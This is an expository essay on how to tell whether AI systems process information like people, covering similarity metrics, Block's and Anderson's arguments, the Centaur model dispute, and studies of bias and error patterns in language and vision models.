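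Other comparisons find milder disagreement. In *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025), RSA and CKA scores correlated at 0.91 across brain regions. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) found that RSA, CKA and Procrustes ranked models in roughly the same order, but much of that agreement came from the gap between trained models and controls. Without the controls, the measures disagreed substantially.

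Even when the measures agree, they can all fail to detect the same difference between networks. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and pushed the units in some of them to specialise in single digits. Accuracy stayed at about 98.5%. Compared with ordinary networks, the specialised ones scored 0.961 on RSA and 0.976 on CKA, about the same as ordinary networks scored with one another. Yet the specialised networks sent different digits through more separate pathways, and they classified 28% of heavily blurred digits correctly, against 32% for the ordinary networks.

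### Similarity matrices from a bias questionnaire

A similarity matrix can be built from a system's outputs as well as from internal measurements. Zhou (2026), in *Cognitive Alignment Deciphered*, applied RSA to answers on a questionnaire about cognitive bias. The questionnaire has 72 everyday scenarios covering 58 biases in five groups: calculation, belief, information, social and memory. Zhou validated it with 330 people, then compared a new sample of 110 younger and older adults with three Chinese language models: Baidu's ERNIE 3.5 8K, DeepSeek V3 and DeepSeek R1.

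Zhou built the similarity matrices by correlating responses across items, and also treated the five groups of biases as a network in which stronger correlations mean stronger connections. People's responses varied more than the models' (a standard deviation of 16.68, against 4.95 to 9.78), and their groups of biases were more closely connected.

| Respondents | Average connection | Most central group |
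|---|---|---|
| Younger adults | 0.107 | Calculation |
| Older adults | 0.150 | Social |
| ERNIE 3.5 8K | 0.055 | Social |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.036 | Social |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.097 | Belief |

In all three models, the information biases had almost no connection to the rest. Zhou concludes that the models encode information in a rigid and fragmented way, while human cognition is integrated and adapts with age.

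The figures only weakly support such a sharp contrast. All the connections are weak, including the human ones, and Zhou reports no margins of error for them. DeepSeek R1 is closer to the younger adults than the older adults are. Comparing a group of people to one model is also a problem. People differ in lasting ways, so someone prone to one bias may be prone to another. If repeated runs of a model differ only through random sampling, its scores on different biases will hardly correlate, however it works internally.

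A more basic objection is that the measurements are questionnaire answers, for people and models alike. A matrix calculated from answers can't contain information that the answers lack. If two systems gave identical answers, their matrices would be identical too, even if one judged by resemblance and the other had memorised the responses. Nili and colleagues allow matrices from behaviour, including similarity judgements and confusions between items, so RSA is a legitimate method here. But the result describes a bias profile and doesn't identify the mechanism that produces it.

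The same applies to Zhou's attempt to change the models with instructions. When Zhou told them to act as a senior cognitive scientist and guard against bias, accuracy rose from 48.65% to 78.24% for DeepSeek V3 and from 70.43% to 84.86% for R1. The matrices and networks became modestly more human-like, which Zhou takes as a partial reshaping of internal representations. But the matrices would probably have changed anyway because the answers had changed. It is still interesting that the models became both more accurate and, on this measure, more like people.

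### Evidence about process

Reaction times can reveal more about process than final answers do, and they are useful even when people make almost no mistakes. In *Visual homogeneity computations in the brain enable solving property-based visual tasks*, 16 people had to find the odd object in an array, and they were right 98.8% of the time, which left few errors for measuring error consistency. The researchers instead measured how different two objects look as 1 divided by the search time, so a search of half a second gives a distance of 2 and a search of two seconds gives 0.5. Average times from two halves of the group correlated at 0.91 across 496 pairs of objects.

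In *Position*, Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) recommend combining several methods to study decisions that weigh several facts. An information board hides the facts of a case until a person chooses to reveal them, and records which ones the person opens first, returns to or studies longest. Eye-tracking gives similar evidence when the facts are already visible. In a think-aloud study, people describe their reasoning while they work, as Newell and Simon's puzzle-solver did.

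These methods can reveal differences that don't show up in choices alone. Researchers often model moral choices as a weighted sum of factors, but Keswani and colleagues cite interviews in which many people described rules with thresholds instead. Such reports may be mistaken, or people may say what they think others want to hear, but researchers can check them by changing one fact at a time. For example, a doctor who claims to disregard age when allocating kidneys should give the same priority to two patients who differ only in age.

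Language models can also write out their reasoning, but Keswani and colleagues cite evidence that this text often differs from the computation that produces the answer. However, researchers can directly change a model's internal states. Muttenthaler and colleagues describe work by Zou and co-authors, who found directions in a model's internal activity related to honesty and altered the activity along them to make the model behave more honestly. If changing a state changes behaviour as predicted, that is evidence that the system uses the state, and a correlation between matrices can't provide such evidence.

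The Linda problem would allow a similar test. If researchers weakened the match between Linda and System D's stored picture of a feminist, D should become less likely to choose the feminist bank teller. The same change should make no difference to System B, which picks the longer option. Researchers can rarely make such a precise change to a human brain, so they usually have to compare direct evidence about the model's internal workings with indirect evidence about people's.

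## Can two systems behave alike and work differently inside?

Insertion sort and merge sort both put a list in order. Insertion sort takes the items one at a time and inserts each among those already sorted, comparing it with the largest first. Merge sort splits the list in half, sorts each half in the same way, and combines the halves by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front items. They return the same result for any given list but use different steps, so in the terms used earlier they are weakly but not strongly equivalent.

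The two algorithms do differ in how many comparisons they make. Insertion sort makes three comparisons to sort 1, 2, 3, 4 and six to sort 4, 3, 2, 1, while merge sort makes four for each. With 1,000 items, insertion sort makes 999 comparisons if the list is already in order and 499,500 if it is in reverse, while merge sort makes fewer than 9,000 either way. Someone who could choose the lists and time the sorting could tell the two apart, unless a programmer added delays to one to match the other's timing.

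### Block's lookup machine

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), by the philosopher Ned Block, describes an extreme case of this possibility. In his thought experiment, a large team lists every conversation two parties could type in an hour in which one party's remarks all make sense, and a machine stores the list. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the judge's next remark, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, picks one and types its fourth sentence. It continues this way for the hour.

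The machine would pass an hour-long Turing test, yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers did all the thinking in advance. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and does brilliantly by relaying each one's moves to the other. So whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a doctrine Block calls psychologism.

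This doesn't mean that a mind has to work like ours. Block also imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films we enjoy, until psychologists on both planets discover that the two species' minds work very differently. It would be chauvinism to decide from this that Martians aren't intelligent. Block claims only that some kinds of processing, such as looking up stored replies, rule intelligence out. So showing that a language model works differently from people doesn't show that it is a lookup table, since it might be more like a Martian.

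*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that his machine's lack of intelligence lies in its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. Questions about current affairs could reveal a difference in behaviour, because the machine answers from a stored list, and a list compiled last year contains no sensible answers about this morning's news. Block had anticipated this example and answers that a castaway who has heard no news for 25 years is still intelligent.

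The more familiar objection is that the list of conversations would be too long to store. If there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words, and an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because the argument is about the concept of intelligence. That seems a fair answer to a philosopher who defines intelligence as a capacity for sensible conversation, but it is much less help to someone studying actual AI systems, none of which could hold such a list. If a system performs well across far more cases than it could have stored, that is evidence that it works out its answers, but not that it does so as people do. Block also points out that a smaller store of replies, combined with conversational tricks, might match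 what most people manage.

### Anderson's mimicry argument

Block's machine copies behaviour by brute force. In *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, the psychologist John Anderson (1978) showed that two systems can also behave alike when neither uses brute force, and can even match step by step. Psychologists were then arguing about how the mind represents a scene that someone imagines. One camp held that it uses something like a picture, and the other that it uses propositions, abstract statements of the kind that also encode what people read.

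Anderson describes any such theory with three processes. Encoding (E) turns a stimulus into an internal state, transformation (T) turns one internal state into another, and decoding (D) turns an internal state into a response. Now take a rival theory with quite different internal states, and suppose that a function f translates each state of the original theory into a distinct state of the rival, and that f⁻¹ translates it back. We can then give the rival these processes, reading each from right to left:

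E\* = f E

T\* = f T f⁻¹

D\* = D f⁻¹

Each transformation translates the state back, performs the original step and translates the result forward again. When the three run in sequence, the translations cancel:

D\* T\* E\* = D f⁻¹ f T f⁻¹ f E = D T E

The rival therefore responds to every stimulus as the original does. It also passes through a matching series of states, so it can reproduce the original's reaction times if each of its steps takes as long as the corresponding step in the original.

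Anderson applies this to a real experiment. Lynn Cooper and Roger Shepard showed people tilted letters and asked whether each was normal or a mirror image. On the picture theory, people turn an image of the letter upright in small steps and then compare it with a stored one, so a letter with a larger tilt takes longer. In Anderson's rival theory, people represent the letter as a list of propositions about its lines, their lengths and their angles. Each step changes only the number that records the letter's orientation, by the same small amount, so this theory also predicts that larger tilts take longer. Because each step changes that number directly, the rival theory doesn't require translating back and forth at every step.

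Anderson concludes that behaviour can test a representation only together with the processes that use it. He thinks that without decisive physiological evidence, psychologists can't establish whether the mind's code for images is pictorial or propositional. Behaviour is still useful, in his view, because an experiment that refutes a theory also refutes every theory that mimics it, and he thought no theory of imagery at the time came close to fitting all the data.

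Frederick Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that the theorem does not support these conclusions. He rejects, among other assumptions, the claim that a reversible translation connects the states of rival theories. He also holds that differences in representation can change performance qualitatively. Anderson concedes part of this, since the mimicking system needs steps of the right duration and nothing guarantees that a plausible system would have them. If people matched complicated pictures as fast as simple ones but slowed down for complicated sentences, a theory with a single code for both could explain this only if the mind processed sentences more slowly than it was able to, which is possible but would be extremely inefficient.

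The argument that different internal processes can produce the same behavior is weakest when a theory specifies in advance how long each step takes or how much information the system can hold. Most comparisons between people and AI systems do not specify these things, so an AI system could match human behavior in many ways without working like a person inside.

### The same outputs from different hidden layers

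Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) studied a similar freedom in neural networks in *Not all solutions are created equal*. They began with a network simple enough to analyse completely. It multiplies an input x by a table of weights W₁ to get a hidden state, then multiplies that state by a second table W₂ to get the output, W₂W₁x. If Q is any matrix with an inverse, we can replace W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹. The output doesn't change, because Q⁻¹Q cancels. Q corresponds to Anderson's translation f.

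Suppose there are two inputs, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the task is to return each one unchanged. The plain network uses the identity matrix, which changes nothing, for both layers. The altered network uses

W₁ = Q = [[1, 1], [0, 1]]

W₂ = Q⁻¹ = [[1, −1], [0, 1]]

In the altered network, the input (1, 0) produces the hidden state (1, 0), and (0, 1) produces (1, 1). The second layer turns (1, 1) into (1 − 1, 1), which is (0, 1), so both answers are still right even though the hidden states have changed. We can compare the hidden states for every pair of inputs by multiplying matching entries and summing. This gives a similarity matrix, the kind of table that representational similarity analysis (RSA) uses. The matrix is [[1, 0], [0, 1]] for the plain network, where the hidden states for the two inputs do not overlap, and [[1, 1], [1, 2]] for the altered network, where they do.

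Braun and colleagues greatly changed the hidden activity of a network that recognises handwritten digits without changing the label it gave any training image. They rearranged its activity for 1,024 images until it formed a picture of two elephants.

Two networks can also have the same hidden layer and behave differently. If we leave the plain network's first layer alone and make its second layer swap the two outputs, every answer changes from right to wrong. The hidden layer's similarity matrix is still [[1, 0], [0, 1]], so an RSA comparison of the hidden layers would find a perfect match between the original network and the altered one.

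Separately trained networks often have similar representations, and so do networks and brains, which is odd if so much freedom exists. Braun and colleagues looked for a pressure that would explain the similarity. Good performance on new data is not enough, because networks with arbitrary hidden layers can also perform well on new data. Robustness to input noise is not enough either, because it depends only on the combined effect of the two layers, W₂W₁, which is the same for the plain and altered networks.

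Small random changes to the weights, however, do about 50% more harm to the altered network than to the plain one. The expected harm grows with the sum of the squared hidden activities plus the sum of the squared second-layer weights, which is 2 + 2 = 4 for the plain network and 3 + 3 = 6 for the altered one. No solution to this task has a total below 4, and every solution with a total of 4 has the plain network's similarity matrix. In general, the solutions most robust to weight noise all share one similarity matrix, which the training data determine. Braun and colleagues call such representations task-specific.

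The proof covers only two-layer linear networks. The researchers also ran simulations with nonlinear networks that classify digits. Rescaling units, duplicating them or adding useless ones didn't change the outputs, but it made the networks more fragile when noise was added to the weights. Connections in the brain also fluctuate, so brains may be under similar pressure to be robust to noise. If so, a match between a brain and a robust network would mean more than a match between two arbitrary networks. Braun and colleagues treat this as a possible explanation and warn against assuming that systems with the same function share representations, or vice versa.

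### Shared information and shared outputs

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) seems to contradict this. It proves that if two systems are representationally similar, they are also functionally similar on every task whose answer depends only on the input. The swapped network looks like a simple counterexample to this result.

Almudévar and Ortega define similarity by the information that representations contain. Two representations are similar if they contain the same information about the input, and functionally similar on a task if they contain the same information about the correct answer. Neither definition requires the systems to give the same answers. Functional similarity requires only that an ideal output layer could extract equally good answers from either representation.

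Here is how the two small networks compare with the plain one under each set of definitions.

| Network | Similarity matrix | Actual outputs | Information in hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered (Q, then Q⁻¹) | Different | Same | Same |
| Swapped outputs | Same | Different | Same |

Braun and colleagues compare the middle two columns, and two systems can match in either one while differing in the other. Almudévar and Ortega's theorem concerns the last column. Both results are correct, and they conflict only in wording.

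Almudévar and Ortega also offer a stricter version, in which one representation must be recoverable from the other by a limited kind of conversion. The plain and altered networks are equivalent if we allow any linear conversion, but not if we allow only rotation and uniform scaling. In tests on 58 vision models, the researchers connected one model's early layers to another's later ones. Pairs whose representations converted almost perfectly into each other nearly always supported similar accuracy, but many pairs with quite different representations did too. The tests compared only models of the same broad type and included no transformers, the design behind most language models.

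The theorem gives only limited reassurance about comparisons with people, because two systems can encode the same information and use it differently. For example, two people may know the same facts about Linda and still disagree about what is probable. Likewise, a model could encode everything a person encodes about her but apply the conjunction rule, while the person judges by resemblance.

### The dispute over Centaur

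These arguments became practical when *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) presented Centaur, a language model that predicts people's choices in psychology experiments. The researchers collected data from 160 experiments, with about 60,000 participants and more than 10 million choices, and rewrote each experiment as text. The collection, Psych-101, includes gambling, memory, learning and planning tasks. They then added a small set of weights, equal to 0.15% of the total, to Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B and trained only those to predict what each participant chose next.

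The table gives Centaur's average prediction error in nats, where lower is better. Psychologists had built the specialised models for particular tasks.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar planning task, new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Gambling task with three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
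| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | None tested |

An error of 0.44 means that Centaur typically gave the participant's actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for the specialised models. Centaur beat them in all but one of the experiments where Binz and colleagues compared them. The last three rows matter more for the claim of generality, because Psych-101 contained the planning task with spaceships but not with magic carpets, and it had no gambling task with exactly three options and no studies of logical reasoning.

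Predicting the next choice is easier when the model can see all the participant's earlier ones. Binz and colleagues therefore also let Centaur play some tasks alone, feeding its own choices back to it. In one gambling task it earned an average of 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored uncertain options about as much as they did. In another test it predicted human responses in economic games with 64% accuracy, but an artificial agent's responses with only 35%. Human participants had shown a similar pattern. Binz and colleagues report that Centaur's internal activity matched human brain activity more closely after the training, though they had not trained it on brain data. They see a model that predicts behaviour across many domains as a step towards a unified theory of cognition and as a tool for developing such theories.

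Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, calls Centaur "absurd". According to *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, a news report by Kritik Bakis, Bowers and his colleagues found that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people commonly manage about seven, and that they could prompt it to give reaction times of one millisecond. Psych-101 includes data from digit-span tests, so Centaur can apparently fit people's answers on lists of ordinary length without having the memory limit that produces them. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers's team nonetheless describes Psych-101 as a useful resource for training and testing language models.

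*Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) raises a more general objection that would stand even if Centaur passed every such test. A theory of cognition has to propose mechanisms that rule out some patterns of behaviour. No serious theory of memory allows memories to become easier to retrieve simply because time has passed, or long lists to be easier to remember than short ones. Centaur could probably learn to predict either pattern if the data contained it. Orr and colleagues conclude that Centaur is on the way to a unified model of behaviour without cognition. They also note that nobody had given people the text versions of the experiments that Centaur received, so people and Centaur were not doing quite the same tasks.

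They add that the model has 7,000 times as many parameters as Psych-101 has choices. This overstates the point a little, because training adjusted only about 100 million parameters, though that is still roughly ten for every choice.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) tested whether other language models could match Centaur's success. It used the two-step task, the planning task with spaceships, which can show whether people only repeat rewarded choices or also reason about which ship leads to which planet. Models that had no training on the task but could look up a description of its structure fitted people's behaviour about as well as Centaur did. In some comparisons the difference was not statistically significant. Models without Centaur's special training also matched brain scans closely.

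This criticism seems the most damaging because it concerns the value of the evidence, not just the definition of a theory. If systems that nobody proposes as models of the mind fit the data about as well as Centaur does, a good fit isn't a strong reason to think that Centaur works like a mind. Da Pelo and colleagues use the term "ascription fallacy" for inferring a matching mechanism from matching performance. The similar fit doesn't show that Centaur works differently from a mind either, and a confident claim that it does would need its own evidence.

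Centaur can be defended more modestly as a simulator of human participants. Musslick (2025) argues that such a simulator must reproduce known effects and generalise to new experiments, but need not explain them. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins without modelling how they fold. Binz, too, suggests using Centaur to try out experiments before running them with people. On this view, the specialised models predict less accurately than Centaur but are still useful as explanations. This position is reasonable, and it claims much less than calling Centaur a step towards a unified theory. Bowers's results suggest that, even as a simulator, Centaur should be checked against people whenever an experiment differs much from those in Psych-101.

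### What strengthens the inference

A match in behaviour is weak evidence that a system works like a person if a system that worked differently would probably match too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system trained on human choices would fit new ones well 95% of the time if it worked like a person and 90% of the time if it did not. A good fit should then multiply the odds that it works like a person by only 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06. A result that had a 90% chance of occurring if the system worked like a person and a 30% chance if it did not would triple the odds.

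Human-like behaviour is therefore weaker evidence of human-like internal workings when a system was trained to reproduce that behaviour. A human-like error that nobody trained for, on a task unlike those in the training data, is stronger evidence. Language models are hard to test this way because their training text includes a great deal of psychology, including the Linda problem.

Choosing items on which the likely procedures give different answers also helps. Suppose a puzzle shows several grids of coloured shapes, each with an answer, and the intended rule is to keep the largest shape. If the largest shape is also on the left in every grid, a solver could score full marks by keeping the shape on the left instead. A grid with the largest shape on the right would show which rule the solver follows. This test takes little effort, but someone has to think of the alternative rule first.

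Researchers can also ask a system to state the rule it used. In 2025 Claas Beger, Melanie Mitchell and colleagues did this with AI models solving puzzles of this kind. When the models received the grids as text, some matched human accuracy, but their rules relied on surface features more often than people's did. When they received the grids as images, accuracy fell sharply, yet many of their rules still captured the intended idea, even though the models failed to apply them. Accuracy alone would have overstated the models' grasp of the intended ideas with text and understated it with images. A system may not have followed the rule it states, so it is best to check the rule against new puzzles.

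Limits are informative for a similar reason. A person's memory span, slowness and typical errors are by-products of how the person works, and there is no particular reason for a system built differently to share them. This is why Centaur's memory span of 256 digits counts against the idea that it works like a person. An engineer could cap its memory at seven digits, but the cap would be as uninformative as the delays added to a sorting program. It would be more convincing if one mechanism, fixed in advance, produced human memory span, reaction times and errors together.

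Comparison systems can show how demanding a test is, as those in Da Pelo and colleagues' study did. Before treating a score as a sign of human-like processing, researchers can run the same test on a system they know works differently. If that system scores just as well, they need a harder test. Anderson's mimics are indistinguishable only to someone who watches from outside, so his argument doesn't cover tests that change a model's internal states, such as the one proposed earlier for System D.

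We make the same inference about other people all the time, on much less evidence. If a colleague says that Linda is probably a feminist bank teller, we assume the colleague reached that answer much as we would have. This is sensible because we already know the colleague has a human brain and upbringing, so we need very little further evidence from the answer itself. System C might give the same answer for the same reason, but we have no such background knowledge about it, so nearly all our evidence has to come from its behaviour.

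## Do AI systems share human biases, and does accuracy bring them closer?

The best-known tests of human bias now reveal little about language models. Kraishan (2026) recounts in *The Long Road to the Same Answer* that GPT-3 made several human-like errors on classic psychology puzzles, and that such errors had weakened or vanished by the time of ChatGPT. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) repeated classic tests on the latest commercial models and did not find the errors that earlier studies had reported. The models may reason better, or the puzzles may have been in their training text. Either way, researchers need less familiar questions to find out which biases current models have.

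Kraishan used 30 management scenarios, five for each of six biases. Each scenario has two versions that differ only in a detail that should make no difference, such as an arbitrary number. The model picks an option on a numbered scale, and its bias score is

s = k × (average answer with the detail − average answer without it) / (number of options − 1)

where k is 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score always means a shift in the direction psychologists expect of people. If the detail moves the average answer from option 5 to option 7 on an 11-point scale, and people should move the same way, the score is 0.2.

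The test covered seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Qwen, none newer than late 2025. Only anchoring, in which a number mentioned earlier pulls a later estimate toward it, appeared in the human direction, and the effect was strong. All seven models showed the reverse of the human pattern on four other biases, but with five scenarios per bias, only the reversal for framing (whether a choice is described as a gain or a loss) was statistically reliable. One of the four was escalation of commitment, the tendency to keep investing in a failing project because of what one has already put in. A reversed score on this bias means that a model was more likely to abandon the project after being told of the earlier investment.

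Such a model is still biased, because an irrelevant detail changes its answer. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, warn against equating less bias with better decisions. Perhaps developers train models to guard against well-known biases and the models overcorrect, but Kraishan's study doesn't test this. The study also had no human participants, so the "human direction" comes from the definition of each bias rather than from people's answers to the same questions.

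Kraishan found no sign that more reasoning makes models less biased, although psychologists often blame human biases on quick, intuitive judgement, which deliberation can correct. Models that reason before answering were, if anything, slightly more biased than matched models that don't, and longer reasoning didn't reliably lower bias scores. The test was not very demanding, because GPT-5.1 wrote only about 117 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning however much Kraishan allowed it. Telling the models to restate every number in the question before answering lowered anchoring in all five scenarios, but with so few scenarios the result narrowly missed statistical significance.

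### Everyday reasoning

The closest match between people and language models comes from questions about ordinary events. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* tested 142 people and 46 models on short scenarios with a choice of two endings. In one, a drink or dish is on the table, someone turns on the stove, and the question is whether the drink or dish gets warmer or colder. The correct answer is colder, because it isn't on the stove. For coffee, 79% of people answered correctly, but for stew, fewer than 1% did.

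Like people, the models were sensitive to details that shouldn't matter. Gemma 4 12B, a fairly small model from Google, matched people best. Across 22 combinations of topic and question format, its preference for the right answer correlated at 0.89 with human accuracy. It was right 61% of the time, compared with 71% for people. DeepSeek-R1 (90%) and GPT-5.2 (87%) were much more accurate but matched people less well.

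Low human accuracy might reflect carelessness, in which case matching it would mean little. To check, the researchers showed a second group of 70 people some questions twice. Accuracy the two times correlated at 0.60, and people who got a question wrong once were much more likely to get it wrong again, so many of the errors were systematic.

The study also examined the models' attention heads, which are components that carry information between words in a text. Some heads responded mainly to content, such as whether Ali is north of a painting or a mountain, and others to the abstract relation "north of". Switching off the content-sensitive heads in Gemma sharply reduced its match with people, while switching off the abstract ones reduced it less than switching off heads at random. This is good evidence that the model's human-like errors depend on content. The researchers conclude that people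 also reason largely by matching patterns, which is plausible, but their evidence about people is only behavioural.

### Moral and social judgement

In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) tested for a more social kind of inconsistency. They told models that a man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. Suppose we think there is a 60% chance that the man is the doctor, that half of doctors perform surgery, and that 5% of nurses do. If we then learn that the man has performed surgery, Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

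(0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.05) ≈ 0.94

that he is the doctor. If the woman performed it instead, the chance that she is the doctor is 0.20 / 0.23, or about 0.87. In an earlier study by Cao and colleagues, people made judgements close to what Bayes' rule required, yet condemned someone else who judged the man likelier to be the doctor, often as sexist.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both old models by now, did the same over five experiments and more than 5,000 trials. They came close to human performance on the probabilities and judged the other person even more harshly than people did. "Hypocrisy" may be too strong a word, because one can accept a statistic and still think badly of someone for saying it aloud, if saying it suggests something about their attitudes.

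The order of the questions also affected Claude's answers more than people's. In at least 99% of trials, the models put the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly 0%. If that is right, anyone who has performed surgery must be the doctor, so the probability should be 100% for a man or a woman. When Claude had to estimate the share of nurses first, all 210 of its final answers were 100%. When it gave that estimate last, its typical answer was 95%, which contradicts the estimate.

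*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models, including versions of GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3, with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than people when self-interest conflicted with the common good. In moral dilemmas, they showed a stronger omission bias (a preference for doing nothing) than people did.

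A second study with 490 people found the omission bias again. It also found that every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", a bias that people didn't have. A model with this bias can reverse its advice when the question is whether to refrain from something instead of whether to do it.

That sensitivity to wording is a problem for the whole field. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral choices changed when the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". They argue that earlier conclusions about models' moral views don't hold. The omission bias is better supported than most such findings because Cheung and colleagues still found it when they varied the wording, but the models they tested are now at least a generation old.

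### Further training and stand-ins for participants

Developers first create a base model by training a language model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. They then train it further to follow instructions, reason step by step or accept images. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of how this later training affects how human-like models are. It introduces Psych-201, a collection of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses, and measures how well models predict each response.

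Base models did better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison across three families of open models. The average gap was 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models trained on images. Psychologists usually call an effect of 0.2 small, so these gaps are slight. In the Qwen family, however, the gap for instruction-following models has grown.

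| Generation | Gap between base and instruction-tuned models (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.16 |

Base models became better at predicting people over the same generations. So newer models still learn to imitate people in their first stage of training, but post-training now removes more of that ability.

One possible reason is that post-trained models are overconfident. That can't be the whole explanation, because overconfidence alone wouldn't change how often a model's favourite answer matches people's choices, and post-trained models' favourite answers matched less often than base models' did. The gap was largest for experiments on language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that training for correct answers overwrites the human habits a base model has learned.

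Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, reached an apparently opposite result. They asked 77 open models which of two things is more like a third, using 128 everyday objects such as a lion, a banjo and a car. They used each model's 35,000 answers to build a map of the objects, then compared it with a map built from human judgements. The maps from instruction-tuned models were clearly closer to the human map than those from base models.

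The two results can both be right because the tasks differ. A base model continues text and often handles direct questions badly, so its answers may be noisy even if its knowledge of lions and banjos is accurate. Psych-201 doesn't require the model to answer questions, only to assign a probability to what a participant did next. Post-training may therefore make a model's answers about concepts more human-like while making it worse at predicting human choices, including mistakes.

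The second effect is more worrying for research that uses models in place of human participants. Most such studies use post-trained models because they are easy to obtain and prompt. Binz and colleagues' results favour base models where researchers can get them, or models trained specifically on human choices, such as Centaur.

Another common remedy is to give the model a persona by describing the participant's age, gender, nationality and so on. In Psych-201, this barely changed the predictions for individuals, with effects between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations. It made little difference even in studies of child development, where age does affect behaviour. Personas may still make a model's answers resemble a population's on average, so they may be more useful for estimating group averages than for predicting what one person will do.

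Average answers can also mislead researchers who use models in place of people. Using Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the hospital experiment could have produced 210 identical answers, with no variation to study. A researcher who relied on the models in Cheung and colleagues' study would have overestimated how much people prefer inaction. A new release can also change the size of an effect without changing its direction, as happened with the two DeepSeek versions on the Linda problem. Models can be useful for trying out questions or finding effects worth testing, but researchers need to check the results against people on the same task and with the same version of the model.

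### Errors in vision

In vision, too, models that match human accuracy don't necessarily make human errors. Of the 45 models that Athreya and Malladi tested in August 2026, 34 recognised silhouettes more accurately than people did. Only four of those 34 shared people's errors as much as people share one another's. For the other 30, the median was 78% of that human-to-human level.

Some of the shortfall comes with higher accuracy, but accuracy can't explain all of it, because several commercial models were as accurate as the four leaders and still had lower error consistency. In 37% of pairs drawn from the 45 models, the more accurate model is the less human-like one.

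The four exceptions show that high accuracy and human-like errors can go together. All four are closed commercial models. Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first among them, and its margin of error includes the human-human ceiling. The order of the four is uncertain because there were only 80 silhouettes.

How closely a model matches people on silhouettes is also a poor predictor of how closely it matches them on other tasks. Athreya and Malladi used four tasks, including picking the odd colour or object out of three, and the models' rankings on different tasks correlated at only 0.15 to 0.62. Meta's DINOv2 was the best of the simpler image networks at matching people's judgements of colour but average at matching their judgements of objects. A designer using a model to predict how people will see a chart would have to test it on the kind of perception the chart relies on.

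Xu and colleagues studied pictures that had been blurred, faded or otherwise distorted. Some amounts of blur may be much harder for people than some losses of contrast, so they put 65 combinations of distortion and severity on a common scale based on how much each lowered human accuracy. The combinations fell into four bands, from nearly normal pictures to ones on which people could only guess. Which mistakes people made depended more on the band than on the type of distortion. A study that averages results for mild and severe blur therefore combines two rather different tests.

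In the two middle bands, where people make errors but aren't guessing, vision-language models (networks that learn from pictures and text together) were the most consistently human-like, but none came close to the human-human ceiling. The silhouette result came from different models and pictures, so the two findings are compatible, but the four models that reached the ceiling on silhouettes may not reach it on distorted photographs.

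### What people and models find hard

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) found that the kinds of question people found harder tended to be easier for models. Their test questions are easy to explain and should be easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Across 19 kinds of question, human and model accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Models struggled with counting objects and reading text in images, which were among the easiest tasks for people.

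The method makes the negative correlation hard to interpret. The researchers wrote the questions to make models fail, and kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once. A random sample of easy questions might show a weaker contrast or none. The human and model figures also cover different sets of questions. The human figures cover 315 candidate questions, while those for the 18 models cover the 136 that survived later checks. One of these checks removed questions that fewer than three of four people could answer. For this reason Kelly and colleagues compare only the order of the categories. The five models used in writing the questions showed the same broad order on all 315, which reduces the concern about different question sets but not the concern about deliberately selecting model failures.

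People and models also made different kinds of errors. A reviewer attributed 244 of the 248 wrong human answers to mistakes by the person rather than faults in the question. Many people slipped, for instance by leaving one out when listing the capital letters in a sentence. About 73% of the models' wrong answers were errors in visual perception.

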